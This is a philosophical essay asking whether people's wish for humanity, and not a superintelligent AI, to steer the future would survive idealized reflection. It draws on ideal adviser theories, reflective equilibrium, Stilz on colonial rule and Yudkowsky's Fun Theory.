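# Whether the wish for humanity to author its own future would survive idealized reflection

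## What the wish for self-authorship is, and what it would mean for it to survive reflection

Self-authorship means that humanity decides the main course of its own future rather than having a good future arranged for it. Many people want this, but the prospect of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task) has made the wish controversial, because a superintelligence might run the world better than people can. Some writers conclude that people should let it do so, and that the preference for human decisions is a prejudice that better-informed people would lose. Others think the preference would survive any amount of information and thought. The disagreement draws on an old question in moral philosophy about what a person would want under ideal conditions, and it matters for how much power people should give to AI systems.

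Most objections to giving AI that power are about bad results. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), for example, describe "gradual disempowerment": AI replaces human labor and thinking bit by bit, until voting, consumer choice and the economy's need for workers no longer keep institutions in line with human interests. Anyone who fears this has a reason to want human control, even if they don't value it for its own sake. To find out whether they want it for any other reason, we have to ask whether they would still want it if AI control carried no risk of bad results.

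### The matched-outcomes case

In two hypothetical futures, people live long, safe and equally happy lives, with the same technology and the same freedom to choose their work, friends and homes. In the first, humans decide the large questions, such as what to do with the resources of space and which new kinds of minds to create, while in the second a trustworthy AI decides them. Someone who still prefers the first future cannot be doing so out of fear of a bad outcome, because the outcomes are stipulated to be equally good.

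The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky poses a similar case in *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay on Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machine "Minds" run a rich and peaceful society. He asks whether readers, given the same quality of life in the same world, wouldn't rather have no Minds to take over the role of main character. In a second version, either existing people could grow more intelligent at a comfortable pace and then decide what sort of galaxy to make, or a superintelligence could decide for them straight away. Only the second version is directly about self-authorship, since a person might dislike living beside greater beings without caring who makes the decisions.

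Yudkowsky imagines a reader protesting that the question is silly because nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth. He replies that this reader has admitted that the Minds are a necessary evil. This reply works against a reader who would remove the Minds if nothing else were lost, but not against one who would not bother even then. The case is meant to distinguish these two readers.

Both kinds of reader exist. The forum post *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* describes the creation of superintelligent agents as a kind of existential catastrophe, even if the agents did what people intended. It holds that it matters who makes the discoveries and inventions, and that humans should "ultimately supply the volition". A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* calls a world "OK" if humans receive less than 1% of all income but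 live well and are treated well. These are quick remarks by two people (the first wrote the post in half an hour), so they don't show how common either reaction is.

The political philosopher Anna Stilz (2015) gives a human version of the case in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*. She supposes that a reformed colonial regime protected its subjects' basic rights reasonably well. If good government were all that mattered, its subjects would have no claim to independence. Stilz expects most people to find benevolent colonialism objectionable anyway, and explains this by saying that citizens are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" of the benefits. The example is less clean than the one with the AI, because real colonizers also professed benevolence, as the United States did in the Philippines. Readers who know that history may not believe in the benevolent colonizer, so some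 of their objection may be distrust.

### Four things people may want

The wish for self-authorship runs together several wishes that can come apart.

One form of the wish is for control of one's own life. People have this control in both futures of the matched-outcomes case, so a person who wanted nothing else should be indifferent between them.

Another form of this wish is for a say in collective decisions. Stilz imagines that in 2011 France had overthrown Qaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given every Libyan the same vote as every French citizen. Each Libyan would then have a say, but Stilz thinks the Libyans would still have a claim to their own political community. Stilz points out that an individual's right to vote cannot explain this claim, because it doesn't settle which group the individual should vote in. Ireland was in roughly this position from 1801 to 1922, when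 it elected members to the British Parliament.

A third wish is that humans, and not other minds, should decide. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for a handoff, which means giving AI systems the power to make most high-stakes decisions. One route is to give political rights to digital minds, which could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. Every human could still have a vote, so someone who wants only a say would have no more reason to complain than any other voter in a huge electorate. But someone who wants humans to decide would have lost almost everything they wanted. Stilz's argument does not by itself extend from Libya to humanity as a whole, because it rests on citizens' valuing a political project that they share, and it does not establish that humanity has such a project.

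The last wish is that the future should really depend on human choices. If an AI adjusted events so that everything turned out the same however a human parliament voted, the parliament could keep all its formal powers and still decide in a sense, but its decisions would make no difference. Yudkowsky has a similar complaint about the Culture, whose citizens play complicated games that have no lasting consequences, and about C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children fight in a war that the lion Aslan wins. Conversely, if an AI worked out everyone's preferences and carried them out, the future would depend on what people want, although nobody would have chosen anything.

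Some of these wishes might survive reflection even if others do not. For example, someone could come to think that a vote matters only for the decisions it produces and still want human choices to have real consequences.

### Terminal and instrumental value

Something has instrumental value if it is valuable for what it brings about, and terminal value if it is valuable for its own sake. Philosophers more often call terminal value "intrinsic value", and EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* treats the two terms as equivalent. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who picks up the car keys to drive to a shop for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, there is no longer any point in having the keys.

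One can tell which kind of value something has by repeatedly asking what is good about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need, which is good because it meets their needs, which is good because it pleases them, until the only answer left is that "it just is". The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed instead imagining a thing existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. The matched-outcomes case resembles Moore's test in that it keeps the other goods the same and varies only who steers the future. It cannot isolate self-authorship completely, because a future with nobody in it has no authors.

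Making the human future and the AI-run future equally good for this comparison is harder than it sounds. The encyclopedia reproduces William Frankena's well-known list of intrinsic goods, which includes freedom, self-expression and "power and experiences of achievement". If achievement is part of a good life, an AI that makes all the great decisions may take some of it away, and the AI-run future must then contain more of some other good to make up for the loss. If someone prefers the human future because it contains more achievement, the comparison has already counted that achievement. They would show a terminal wish for self-authorship only if they still preferred the human future after the compensation.

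The encyclopedia draws a related distinction between what is good for a particular person and what is morally good. A villain's health is good for the villain, but one may doubt that it makes the world better. Similarly, self-authorship could be good for humans, and for its own sake, without giving other beings much reason to promote it.

### Why the origin of the wish does not settle the matter

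Critics of the wish often explain it away. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes how, once AI surpasses people, standing in its way might look like the most parochial selfishness. The critics Yudkowsky imagines attribute the wish to status, saying that people with small and mean souls cannot bear anyone being better than they are. Another possible explanation is evolutionary. The philosopher Roger Crisp has suggested that people value accomplishment apart from pleasure only because early societies that valued it did better than others.

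According to Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), such an explanation would have to show that a certain process led someone to hold a belief, and that the process is "off track", meaning that it has no tendency to produce true beliefs. Deciding what to believe by flipping a coin is an off-track process. If both conditions hold, the person's belief is unjustified. A causal story alone is not enough, because every belief has a cause. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the theory is right, Marx may have later found good reasons for the ideas, which a critic would have to answer.

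Even a successful debunking argument only removes a justification for a belief, without showing that the belief is false. The same argument may also undermine other beliefs. Evolution presumably explains why people think pleasure is good and pain is bad, so a critic who debunks self-authorship and then judges futures by welfare alone must explain why the argument doesn't apply to welfare too. Kahane also points out that these arguments presuppose objectivism, the view that there are facts about value independent of anyone's attitudes. If there are no such facts, it is no objection that evolution didn't shape our beliefs to match them.

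For an objectivist, though, the threat is real, and the matched-outcomes case makes it stronger. Kahane observes that a belief's origins matter most when only intuition is left to support it. Because the case makes the outcomes equal, it removes most of the reasons a defender would normally give. If only the intuition that humans should decide is left, an explanation of where it came from could undermine it. Yudkowsky takes a similar middle position in *The Genetic Fallacy*. He argues that a suspicious source is a fair reason for doubt when other evidence is lacking, and that the fallacy is to treat the source as decisive when there are other justifications to consider.

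Explanations from culture raise the same difficulty. Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, calls it "genealogical anxiety", the worry that a value will lose its standing once people see how accidental its origins are. Bernard Williams thought that liberal ideas had replaced the old European order without necessarily winning an argument, since the two sides shared no aim by which to judge between them. Srinivasan replies that Williams holds ethics to a stricter standard than science. Supporters of some older, supernatural worldviews would have had no reason of their own to welcome modern science either, and Williams does not count that against science.

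So a person who has the wish should know its history, and the question is whether they would keep the wish if they knew that and everything else relevant.

### What surviving reflection means

Idealized reflection is the thinking a person would do with full information, sound reasoning and enough time and experience. An attitude is reflectively stable if its holder would keep it after such reflection. An attitude is parochial if its holder has it only because of their culture, their era or a failure to picture the alternatives. A wish that began in a particular culture is not parochial if it later rests on better reasons.

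A wish can be stable under reflection even if it is purely instrumental. If AI systems were in fact untrustworthy, people who wanted human control only as a means to other ends would still want it with full information. Stability under reflection also differs from persistence over time. After American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, a nationalist movement pressed for its return, but by Stilz's account 93 percent of voters later supported statehood. That change in attitudes does not show what the earlier nationalists would have wanted on reflection.

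There are several standards for good enough reflection. On the ideal adviser theory, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want for their actual self. A person reaches reflective equilibrium when they have revised their particular judgments, principles and background theories in light of one another until they fit together. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it, which is a much weaker standard but one that real people can meet.

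Whichever standard one uses, the result could be any of these:

- People would keep the wish.
- They would drop it.
- They would keep it but judge that other things outweigh it.
- Some people would keep it and others would not.
- There is no fact of the matter, because reflection could reasonably go more than one way. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues along these lines that a person cannot forever aim to approximate an idealized self, and has to create a self by choosing.

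A wish can be outweighed without being dropped. Bentham's Bulldog remarks that taking away one person's vote would be worth it if that prevented a war that would wipe out a continent. Suppose someone gives up their vote for this reason, the danger passes, and they can have the vote back without affecting any outcome. If they want it back, they still have the wish, and preventing the war had outweighed it. They have dropped the wish if they see no point in having the vote back because they think voting only ever mattered as a way to get good decisions.

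Bentham's Bulldog gives two arguments for handoff. The first is that the value of democratic participation is plausibly instrumental. The second is that even if it is not, handoff might benefit billions of digital minds for every human who loses influence. The second argument depends on enormous stakes, which the matched-outcomes case removes, so someone persuaded only by that argument would still choose the human-run future in that case.

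The difference between an outweighed wish and an abandoned one matters in practice, because an outweighed wish still counts for something. Stilz, for example, argues that when groups have just treatment and full voting rights but remain alienated from their state, their claim to redraw its boundaries can justify moderate burdens on others, though perhaps not heavy ones. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system while AIs direct the use of most of the remaining cosmos. That would give people whose wish was outweighed much of what they want, while people who had abandoned the wish would have no reason of their own to ask for it.

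## Ideal advisers and reflective equilibrium as tests

Whether the wish for self-authorship survives reflection depends partly on what counts as reflection. Full-information theories, including the ideal adviser theory, start by treating the wish differently than reflective equilibrium does, so who has to argue for what depends on which standard is used.

The case for full information begins with desires that rest on simple mistakes. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson 2013) gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, when it holds bleach. Henry Sidgwick suggested in 1874 that a person's good might be what they would desire if they foresaw all the consequences of the actions open to them. Later philosophers turned this suggestion into several more exact tests.

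### Brandt: exposing a desire to the facts

Richard Brandt's test, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is a psychological procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy". It applies mainly to intrinsic desires, which a person would still have after setting aside all thought of the consequences. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt allows no other influence, such as someone's prestige, evaluative language, or reward and punishment, because any of these could bring in values from outside. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it disappears under this procedure and as rational otherwise.

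Brandt thought that desires with certain kinds of origin would tend to disappear. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes four kinds, and the wish for self-authorship could have any of them:

- **False belief.** Someone may want to be a stockbroker because they think their parents want them to be rich, when the parents only want them to be happy. Similarly, someone may want humans to stay in charge because they think an AI-run world would have to be dull.
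- **Culture instead of experience.** People look down on low-prestige jobs that they might enjoy if they tried them. Nobody has lived in a world run by a trustworthy AI, so everyone's picture of it comes from novels, films and political tradition. This applies to people who like the idea too.
- **Untypical examples.** A person bitten once by a dog may assume that all dogs bite. The outsiders who have ruled other peoples so far were humans with interests of their own, and an AI might not be like them.
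- **Early deprivation.** Childhood powerlessness can produce a drive for power. A people that spent generations under foreign rule might want self-rule for a similar reason.

It doesn't follow that the wish would disappear. Piper doubts that people who grew up poor stop wanting wealth when they reflect on why they want it, and thinks reflection may even strengthen the desire. People from a former colony who think hard about its history may likewise come to care more about self-rule.

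Brandt worried about making the test too strict. In a passage that Piper quotes, he considers calling a desire irrational whenever reminders of how it arose could conceivably weaken it. Affection for one's mother and a liking for Christmas carols would then be irrational, along with nearly everything else people learn to like. So the test must depend on whether the desire would actually go away. Brandt accepts that some desires learned early in life may resist any amount of information, and that they then count as rational. Sennett objects that, by this standard, an alcoholic who knows exactly what harm drinking has done and still cannot stop wanting to drink would have a rational desire.

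The wish for self-authorship would probably pass Brandt's test in many people. Small children already insist on doing things for themselves, and a desire that starts so early may be very hard to remove with facts. But passing would do little to vindicate the wish. Sennett proposes calling a desire irrational if the facts weaken it, rational if they create or strengthen it, and non-rational if they have no effect. On this proposal, a defender would have to show that learning more about both futures makes people want self-authorship more. Otherwise the wish could be both stable under reflection and parochial, because upbringing had fixed it too firmly for information to change it.

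### Railton: what A+ would want A to want

Peter Railton's theory distinguishes the actual person, A, from A+, who is A with full and vivid information about A's own psychology and circumstances, and without errors of reasoning. Something is good for A if A+, thinking about A's situation, would want A to want it, regardless of what A+ wants for A+.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, discusses Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk, although clear liquids would help and milk would not. The informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. The actual Lonnie can also discover without an adviser that clear liquids help. If he happens to drink something clear and feels better, he may come to want it the next time he is ill. Railton thinks people's wants often move towards their interests in this way.

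Countries can learn about self-government by the same kind of trial and error, since they can gain independence, lose it, or join a larger state and leave again. Humanity could learn about a handoff like this only if the handoff were gradual or reversible. If it were permanent, people who found they missed making the decisions could not act on what they had learned.

In Railton's theory, whether A+, the fully informed version of A, would want A to want self-authorship depends on what A+ wants for A as an end. Zhuang argues that this part of the theory is a problem. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, not knowing that there is a music festival nearby. If listening to music is good for David for its own sake, we still need a way to tell that the informed David would want him to go to the festival.

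Zhuang considers three answers and rejects them all. If we cannot tell without already knowing that music is good for David, the theory is circular. If we infer it from David's present love of music, his good depends on his present attitudes, which Railton wanted to avoid. If we infer it from the tastes David would have after acquiring full information, it is unclear why those tastes should matter to David if he feels nothing for music now.

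I think the first of these is less damaging than Zhuang suggests, because a definition can be correct even if it is hard to apply. But the difficulty matters a great deal here. Defenders of self-authorship who expect A+ to share the wish are usually relying on the fact that A has it now, while critics who expect A+ to be indifferent are usually assuming that informed people care only about results, so neither group has learned anything about A+.

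A contributor to *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of these theories, suggests studying what makes people's desires change as they learn more, and looking for those causes directly. The contributor's candidates include fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy. If people kept valuing autonomy as they learned more, that would be some evidence that A+ would value it too. But A+ might value only autonomy in A's own life, which people have in both of the matched futures.

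A+ might also give different people different advice. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, doubts that any one kind of life is appropriate for all individuals, or any one set of norms for all societies. Wanting to help shape history might be good for a born campaigner but not for someone who dreads responsibility.

### Lewis and Smith: what we would value under ideal conditions

David Lewis, in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which he defines as desiring to desire it. An addict may desire a drug without valuing it, because they wish to be rid of the desire. On this account, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis requires accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

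Lewis's test can separate people who feel the same way about the matched futures. A woman might picture both in detail and still want humans to decide, but see this desire as vanity and gladly lose it if she could. Her brother might be happy to let the AI run everything, but think less of himself for it and wish he cared more. By Lewis's test, he values self-authorship, although he hardly desires it, and she does not. Asking them which future they prefer would therefore give the wrong answer about whether they value self-authorship.

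In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. On his account, a fully rational person has true beliefs and a coherent, unified set of desires. The coherence requirement favors the wish for humanity to author its own future if that wish makes sense of other things the person wants, such as independence for small nations or a say at work. It counts against the wish if the wish is unconnected to the person's other desires.

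Smith also expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires. This is a problem for the wish that humans in particular should be in charge, because a rational being of another kind would presumably not share it. A more general desire, that each kind of being should decide its own future, has a better chance of being shared. But anyone who holds it would have to extend it to digital minds, and might then have to accept that humans will not decide very much.

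### An adviser with nothing left to find out

All these tests have some difficulty accounting for the value of finding things out. In Muehlhauser and Williamson's example, a person who wants to see a film needs to look up when it is showing. The fully informed version of this person already knows the times and has no desire to look anything up. If we asked only what the informed version would want to do, looking up the times would seem worthless.

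Deciding humanity's future partly involves finding out what would be good. A person who already knew the best use of every galaxy would see no point in a long public debate about it. On Brandt's test, a desire is irrational if it would disappear under full information, so the desire for this debate might count as irrational only because a fully informed person would no longer need the debate.

Railton's theory avoids the problem with the film because A+ knows that A doesn't know the times, and so would want A to look them up. But this doesn't yet help the defender of self-authorship. If looking up the times is good only as a way of getting to the cinema, it would be even better for somebody to tell A the times, and in the matched-outcomes case the AI can do this for humanity. The defender is right only if A+ would want A to find the answer even when someone else could provide it.

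Railton's theory allows A+ to want A to decide without A+'s advice, just as someone who has solved a crossword may want a friend to solve it without help. This is coherent because A+ can advise A to decide alone without revealing which option is best. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that A+ can reasonably want A to want only what A could rationally come to want, which depends on what information A+ could reliably convey to A. Advice to decide for oneself seems to meet this condition, as long as the reasons for it don't give away the answer.

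But A+ may be a poor judge of this. A+ knows everything, and may find it hard to appreciate what it is like to have an open question. Sobel similarly points out that someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anyone would. A+ may underrate the pleasure and dignity of working things out, as adults underrate children's games. A+ could also make the opposite mistake and envy A for having something left to discover.

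So if A+ advised A to leave the decisions to an AI, we would have a particular reason to doubt the advice. That doubt applies to only part of the wish. Someone can want the future to depend on human choices without seeing any value in choosing ignorantly. A+ could know exactly which future is best and still care, or not care, whether humans brought it about.

### Whether any adviser could compare the lives

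Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each published criticisms of full-information theories. All four doubted that one person could have an accurate idea of everything their life might include. Sobel concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach is unworkable.

Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good", illustrates the difficulty by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice of life. A person who tries licorice and then peach can compare them because their tastes stay the same throughout. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is different because living either life changes what a person is able to appreciate. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that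 they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

The two matched futures would probably give people different tastes. People who grow up making decisions that matter may acquire a taste for responsibility and a tolerance for quarrels. People who grow up with a trustworthy AI in charge may acquire a capacity for play that the others find frivolous. An adviser who kept one set of tastes would underrate the future that produced the other. Whether such changes would discredit the judgment of people who had lived under AI is discussed later, under transformative experience.

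Sobel considers whether an adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. He raises two objections, which Muehlhauser and Williamson summarize. Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook has changed, and the process might drive the adviser mad. One could require that the adviser stay sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the original person would stay sane through the process.

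Rosati's other objection is that the informed self may be a stranger to the person it advises. A tactless person's adviser needs empathy to understand how much that person hurts their friends. The tactless person may have no empathy, and so may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for them. Rosati compares this to someone who hates chocolate and hears that a chocolate-loving version of themselves recommends chocolate pie. The objection assumes that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be "completely alien" to that person's own, as Noggle puts it in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*. If A+ had no interest in who runs the world, A could reasonably question whether that has any bearing on A.

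In reply to Rosati, Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their informed selves wanted for them, and suggests asking only what a person would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. Beaulieu also replies to Rosati, arguing in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's ideals about what kind of person to be can be part of their motivations. If so, a person whose ideal is to take responsibility for the future has an adviser who starts out with that ideal too. Norlin's suggestion seems more useful for self-authorship, because it doesn't require a perfect comparison of lives and leaves a test people could at least begin to carry out.

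These objections weaken the arguments of both critics and defenders of the wish. If no adviser can compare the two futures, neither side can say whether fully informed people would keep the wish or drop it.

### A parliament of advisers

Muehlhauser and Williamson discuss Sobel's objections because those objections may also apply to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal about what an AI should do. They reply that the two ideas have different purposes. An ideal adviser theory explains what it is for something to be good for someone, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. Extrapolating a person's wishes is a way to find out what is good for them, and an approximately correct answer may be enough.

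They borrow a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It replaces the single adviser who has lived every life with many versions of the person, which start from different times and develop along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote and trade. This deals with Sobel's complaint that a person's informed selves at different times would give conflicting advice. It also makes the amnesia unnecessary, since no member has to live more than one life.

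In a parliament on self-authorship, some members might care intensely about it and others hardly at all. Those who cared could trade other things for it, so that the parliament upheld the wish even if most members were indifferent. We would then know that the wish had weight for the person overall, though perhaps not that they would have it after any single course of reflection.

Muehlhauser and Williamson admit several weaknesses. No member of the parliament can compare their life with all the others. If most of the possible paths lead to madness, choosing members at random gives a "vote by the mad". Detailed simulations of people might also be people, to whom we would have obligations. A commenter on their article wonders why a parliament should be acceptable for settling disagreements within a person when nobody accepts one as the final solution to disagreements between people.

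The parliament also does little to answer Sobel's remaining objection. An adviser used to a far higher level of existence might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone might judge their own life after a severe brain injury by comparing it with life before. Such an adviser could judge self-government just as unfairly. A+ might find a human legislature so inept compared with itself that it would recommend a handoff out of something like embarrassment.

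Yudkowsky replies in the comments that this bias comes from measuring gains and losses against one's own position. People typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser who assessed outcomes directly, and knew how the actual person would experience them, would not see ordinary life as a terrible loss. Another commenter points out that the obvious advice would be to raise such a limited person to the adviser's level. On that view, A+ would want people to become better at deciding and would have no reason to want them to stop deciding.

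Yudkowsky also denies that living a life always makes someone the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't think this is a reason to give it to him. He would rather judge the lives he might lead by his present values. This would prevent the wish for self-authorship from being overruled by people who had merely become used to living without it. But it would protect present prejudices in the same way, unless there is some way to distinguish corrupting experiences from instructive ones without relying on the person's present values.

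### Why idealize at all

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises a more basic problem. Charging a watch's batteries makes sense because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and there would be no reason to charge the batteries. Enoch argues that, similarly, we have a reason to improve people's desires if the desires track independent facts about what is good. But full-information theorists usually believe that informed desires make things good, and in that case it is unclear why they don't settle for the desires people actually have.

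Sobel criticized full-information theories in 1994, but in *Subjectivism and Idealization* he defends them against this objection. He replies that there are facts for an informed desire to track, namely what the options would be like. A careful ice-cream taster cleanses the palate between flavors to taste each one properly, and doesn't need to assume that some flavor is objectively the best. Someone who wants a thing because they misunderstand it does not, in a sense, want the thing as it is.

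I find this reply persuasive. The full-information test still has a modest use, because it can expose mistaken pictures of a future even if no adviser could ever compare the futures perfectly. Some people who want self-authorship may be picturing a wise assembly that deliberates calmly about the galaxies. If they would lose interest on seeing the lobbying, the boredom and the narrow votes, they never wanted self-authorship as it would be. Likewise, some people who would welcome the AI may be picturing a permanent holiday, and if they would lose interest on seeing what life under it would be like, they never wanted that life either.

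Accepting Enoch's argument would change what the result means. If there are independent facts about the value of self-authorship, an informed person's wish for it is only evidence about those facts, and could be misleading. On Sobel's view, the informed wish cannot be mistaken about the person's good, because there is no further fact about that good.

### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

Nelson Goodman described the basic idea of reflective equilibrium, a test that needs no adviser, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he applied it to logic. We justify particular inferences by showing that they follow the rules, and we justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it.

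Reflective equilibrium begins with a person's considered judgments, the moral judgments they make calmly and with confidence. Rawls excludes judgments made when someone is upset or frightened, or stands to gain from the answer. In narrow reflective equilibrium, the person looks for principles that fit the considered judgments and adjusts both until they agree. The result may do little more than tidy up what the person already thought.

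Wide reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed in a 1979 paper, also includes background theories, such as theories of what a person is, how societies work and what morality is for. The person considers rival sets of principles and the best arguments for each. Daniels adds that the background theories should have some support apart from the judgments that the principles are meant to fit, so that the person doesn't count the same intuition twice.

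The wish for self-authorship can enter this process only as a judgment, for instance that the human-run future is the better of the two matched futures. That judgment fails Rawls's conditions if it is made out of fear of AI. It is less clear whether it also fails them when the people judging in favor of humans are themselves human. The matched-outcomes case reduces this concern a little, since nobody in it would be happier or safer if humans were in charge, but a person may still enjoy the thought of belonging to the group that decides.

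### Who has to argue for what

If the judgment meets the conditions, it has some weight before anyone has argued for it. A critic who wants a person to abandon it has to offer a conflicting principle or theory and show that it deserves more confidence than the judgment.

Full-information theories give the present wish no weight of its own. It is one of the things the process starts with, and all that matters is whether it remains at the end. So a person who claims that self-authorship is good for them is making a prediction about a hypothetical, fully informed version of themselves, and having the wish now does not establish that prediction. Brandt's version is a partial exception, because it counts a desire as rational until the facts remove it. Even then, critics don't have to give a reason against the wish, only show that exposure to the facts would make it fade.

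Brandt thought that reflective equilibrium accepted initial judgments too easily. Making a set of beliefs coherent does not make it credible unless some of the beliefs were credible to begin with, and a person's initial judgments may be only the prejudices of their upbringing. Many nineteenth-century men, for example, were calm and confident in their view that women should not vote. Daniels answers that wide equilibrium exposes such judgments to theories from outside the person's moral outlook, including explanations of where the judgments came from. Sennett reports that Daniels also argues that Brandt cannot consistently require both that ethics rest on facts and logic alone and that a moral code appeal to people's actual or rational desires.

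I think Daniels is right that the initial weight is harmless so long as people are willing to revise. But it does not automatically favor self-authorship, because other judgments have initial weight too. A person who is sure from the beginning that only welfare matters has no initial judgment favoring self-authorship in the matched futures, so its defender, rather than its critic, has to find an argument that would change their mind.

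### One round of revision

Suppose Nadia makes three considered judgments. She thinks that the human-run future is the better of the two matched futures, that benevolent colonial rule is objectionable even when it protects people's rights, and that a splendid monument nobody ever sees does not make a world better.

She then comes across the welfare principle: *if two futures are equally good for everyone who lives in them, neither is better than the other.* It explains her judgment about the monument very well. But it conflicts with her judgment about the matched futures, and it leaves her unable to say what is wrong with colonial rule when the subjects are just as well off.

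In narrow equilibrium, Nadia looks for principles that fit all three judgments. She tries the self-rule principle: *people have a claim to decide the matters they share, even if others would decide them equally well.* This accounts for her judgments about colonialism and AI. It doesn't apply to the monument, so she keeps the welfare principle for cases where nobody's claim to decide is at stake. Her views are now consistent, but she has only arranged them to keep everything she started with.

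Wide equilibrium is harder for Nadia because the welfare principle has independent support from the idea that nothing can matter unless it affects how someone's life goes. She also becomes less sure of her reaction to benevolent colonialism when she realizes it may be partly distrust of colonizers. Stilz's view that citizens value a shared political project does support the self-rule principle without relying on any intuition about AI, but Nadia has to admit that humanity may not have such a project yet.

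Next she tries the self-rule principle on a new case. The passengers on an aircraft share an interest in landing safely, and the autopilot lands the plane as well as any human would. Nadia thinks the passengers have a claim to choose where they are going, but not to vote on the angle of the flaps. So she revises the principle to cover only the choice of goals, and her judgment about the matched futures changes with it. She still prefers that humans choose the goals for the future, but no longer minds if an AI works out how to achieve them.

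Nadia's wish has survived this round of revision in a narrower form. Someone who trusted the welfare principle more than she does could have given up the judgments about colonialism and AI instead, and ended with equally coherent views. Her next round would probably have to start with the distinction between goals and means, which is much clearer on an aircraft than in politics, where people often discover what they want by arguing about how to get it.

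## The view that reflection would keep the wish: Fun Theory

Nadia was happy for an AI to work out the means as long as humans chose the goals, but Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people would want a larger role. In Fun Theory, a series of posts from December 2008 and January 2009, he argued that people would not want a superintelligence to do everything for them, even if it did everything well.

*Fun Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the posts, defines the subject as the study of how to design a future society for fun. The word "fun" is slightly misleading, because Yudkowsky uses it to mean whatever makes a life good. In a comment on his *Free to Optimize* (2009), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether someone could have different amounts of fun in two situations while having exactly the same brain state. Yudkowsky said yes, because it matters whether the girl you love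 is a real person or a puppet, even if you never find out. On this view, an AI could not satisfy the wish for self-authorship by making people feel as though they were in charge.

Yudkowsky starts from George Orwell's complaint that nobody seems able to describe a heaven where people would want to live. In *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, he blames this partly on imagining the moment people first hear the good news. A tired peasant is delighted to hear that he will never have to work again, but may be less delighted two months later. Yudkowsky therefore recommends picturing an ordinary day for someone who has already settled in. This is a modest form of idealized reflection, since it replaces a first impression with a more accurate picture. According to the LessWrong page, people might decide on reflection to drop some of their values, such as bloodlust, but would want to keep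 many others. Yudkowsky counts steering one's own future among those worth keeping.

### What is missing from the Culture

The citizens of Iain M. Banks's Culture live for about four hundred years in perfect health, look however they like, and have glands that release pleasant drugs on command. The Minds run everything important. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky complains that when citizens want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. They don't seem to get any smarter as they age, and they eventually choose to die, and Yudkowsky suspects the two are related.

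Banks saw part of the problem. He wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless", and he gave its people good works to do among less advanced civilizations. Yudkowsky doesn't think this helps, because the Minds could do the good works better and faster, and one day there might be nobody left to rescue.

He finds the same fault in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. The lion Aslan has gathered an army before the four children arrive, so the White Witch would presumably lose even without them. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense if Aslan were absent and the children had to lead the army themselves.

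Narnia is a poor test of what people would want, though, because readers want suspense. The Narnians themselves want the winter to end and have no reason to care who ends it. Yudkowsky agrees that rescue comes first, and says he wouldn't mind whether he or an AI cured cancer. The Culture is a better test because nobody there needs rescuing, but it is also a setting for novels, and a loss that makes a novel worse wouldn't necessarily make people's lives worse. *31 Laws of Fun* says only that losing "main character" status to gods is undesirable in fiction and *probably* in real life.

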